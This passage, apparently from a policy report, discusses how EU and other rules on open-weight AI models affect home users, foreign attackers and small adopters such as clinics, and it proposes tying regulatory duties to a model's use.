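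These rules can change how companies behave, since companies need customers, contracts and sometimes licences. A hospital that could lose its funding is unlikely to deploy a model secretly. But a person who runs a model at home has no contract to lose, and a regulator usually won't know the copy exists. Criminal law still applies to what that person does with the model.

Foreign attackers are even harder to regulate. The espionage group Vapor Panda, for example, would not have documented its changes to a model for the European Commission. Regulation can still help indirectly if it makes victims' systems more secure.

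European rules might affect foreign attackers by changing the model that everyone downloads. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this would work. Some people think a company can write extra documents for Europe and leave its model unchanged. Others think the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, so signatories will adopt them worldwide rather than pay for separate versions.

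Open weights strengthen the case that EU rules would have a worldwide effect. If a developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data to satisfy the AI Office, an attacker in any country who downloaded the model would get the filtered version. But a Chinese developer could decide that the European market isn't worth the effort and not release its models there. The AI Office is also short of staff and money for its task, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, so developers may interpret the Code for themselves.

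### Whether strict rules slow adoption

The Commission set a high threshold for regulating firms that modify models so that most could build on existing models without new duties. Fixed costs weigh most on small projects. Suppose the paperwork for an adapted model cost $15,000. That would be about 10% of the computing bill for the larger SEA-LION model, but more than five times the $2,700 bill for the small one. A clinic with a small budget might give up on adapting a model that could have benefited it and its patients.

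There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Schwab and colleagues found that countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, while Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the strictest bills. None of these bills had passed by the end of July 2026. The study can't show whether strict rules hold back an industry or whether countries with large industries avoid strict rules. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada prefers rules for individual sectors because its priority is to commercialise AI.

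Some rules may reduce adoption very little. After Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, chatbots on Chilean commercial sites began to identify themselves. The industry resisted at first, but the companies evidently kept their chatbots. Clear rules could even encourage a cautious hospital to adopt AI, because the hospital would know which tests it had to run.

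When rules are unclear, firms make their own arrangements, which may be expensive to change once the regulator decides what it will accept. Thresholds that differ between jurisdictions, such as the EU and South Korea, also add work for companies that sell in both.

Rules that put most of the burden on firms that modify models could also push those firms back towards closed models. A hospital has to do more documentation if it adapts an open-weight model than if it buys access to a closed one, where it can leave much of that work to the supplier. If the difference is large, the hospital may choose the closed model and lose the independence that made the open one attractive.

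A better approach would tie the duties to the use as well as the amount of computing. A firm that fine-tunes a model to sort letters could just keep a record of its changes. A firm that adapts the same model to recommend drug doses or control a water network should have to retest it, even if the fine-tuning cost only $100. Governments could pay for shared tests in these fields so that small hospitals and utilities don't each have to design their own.
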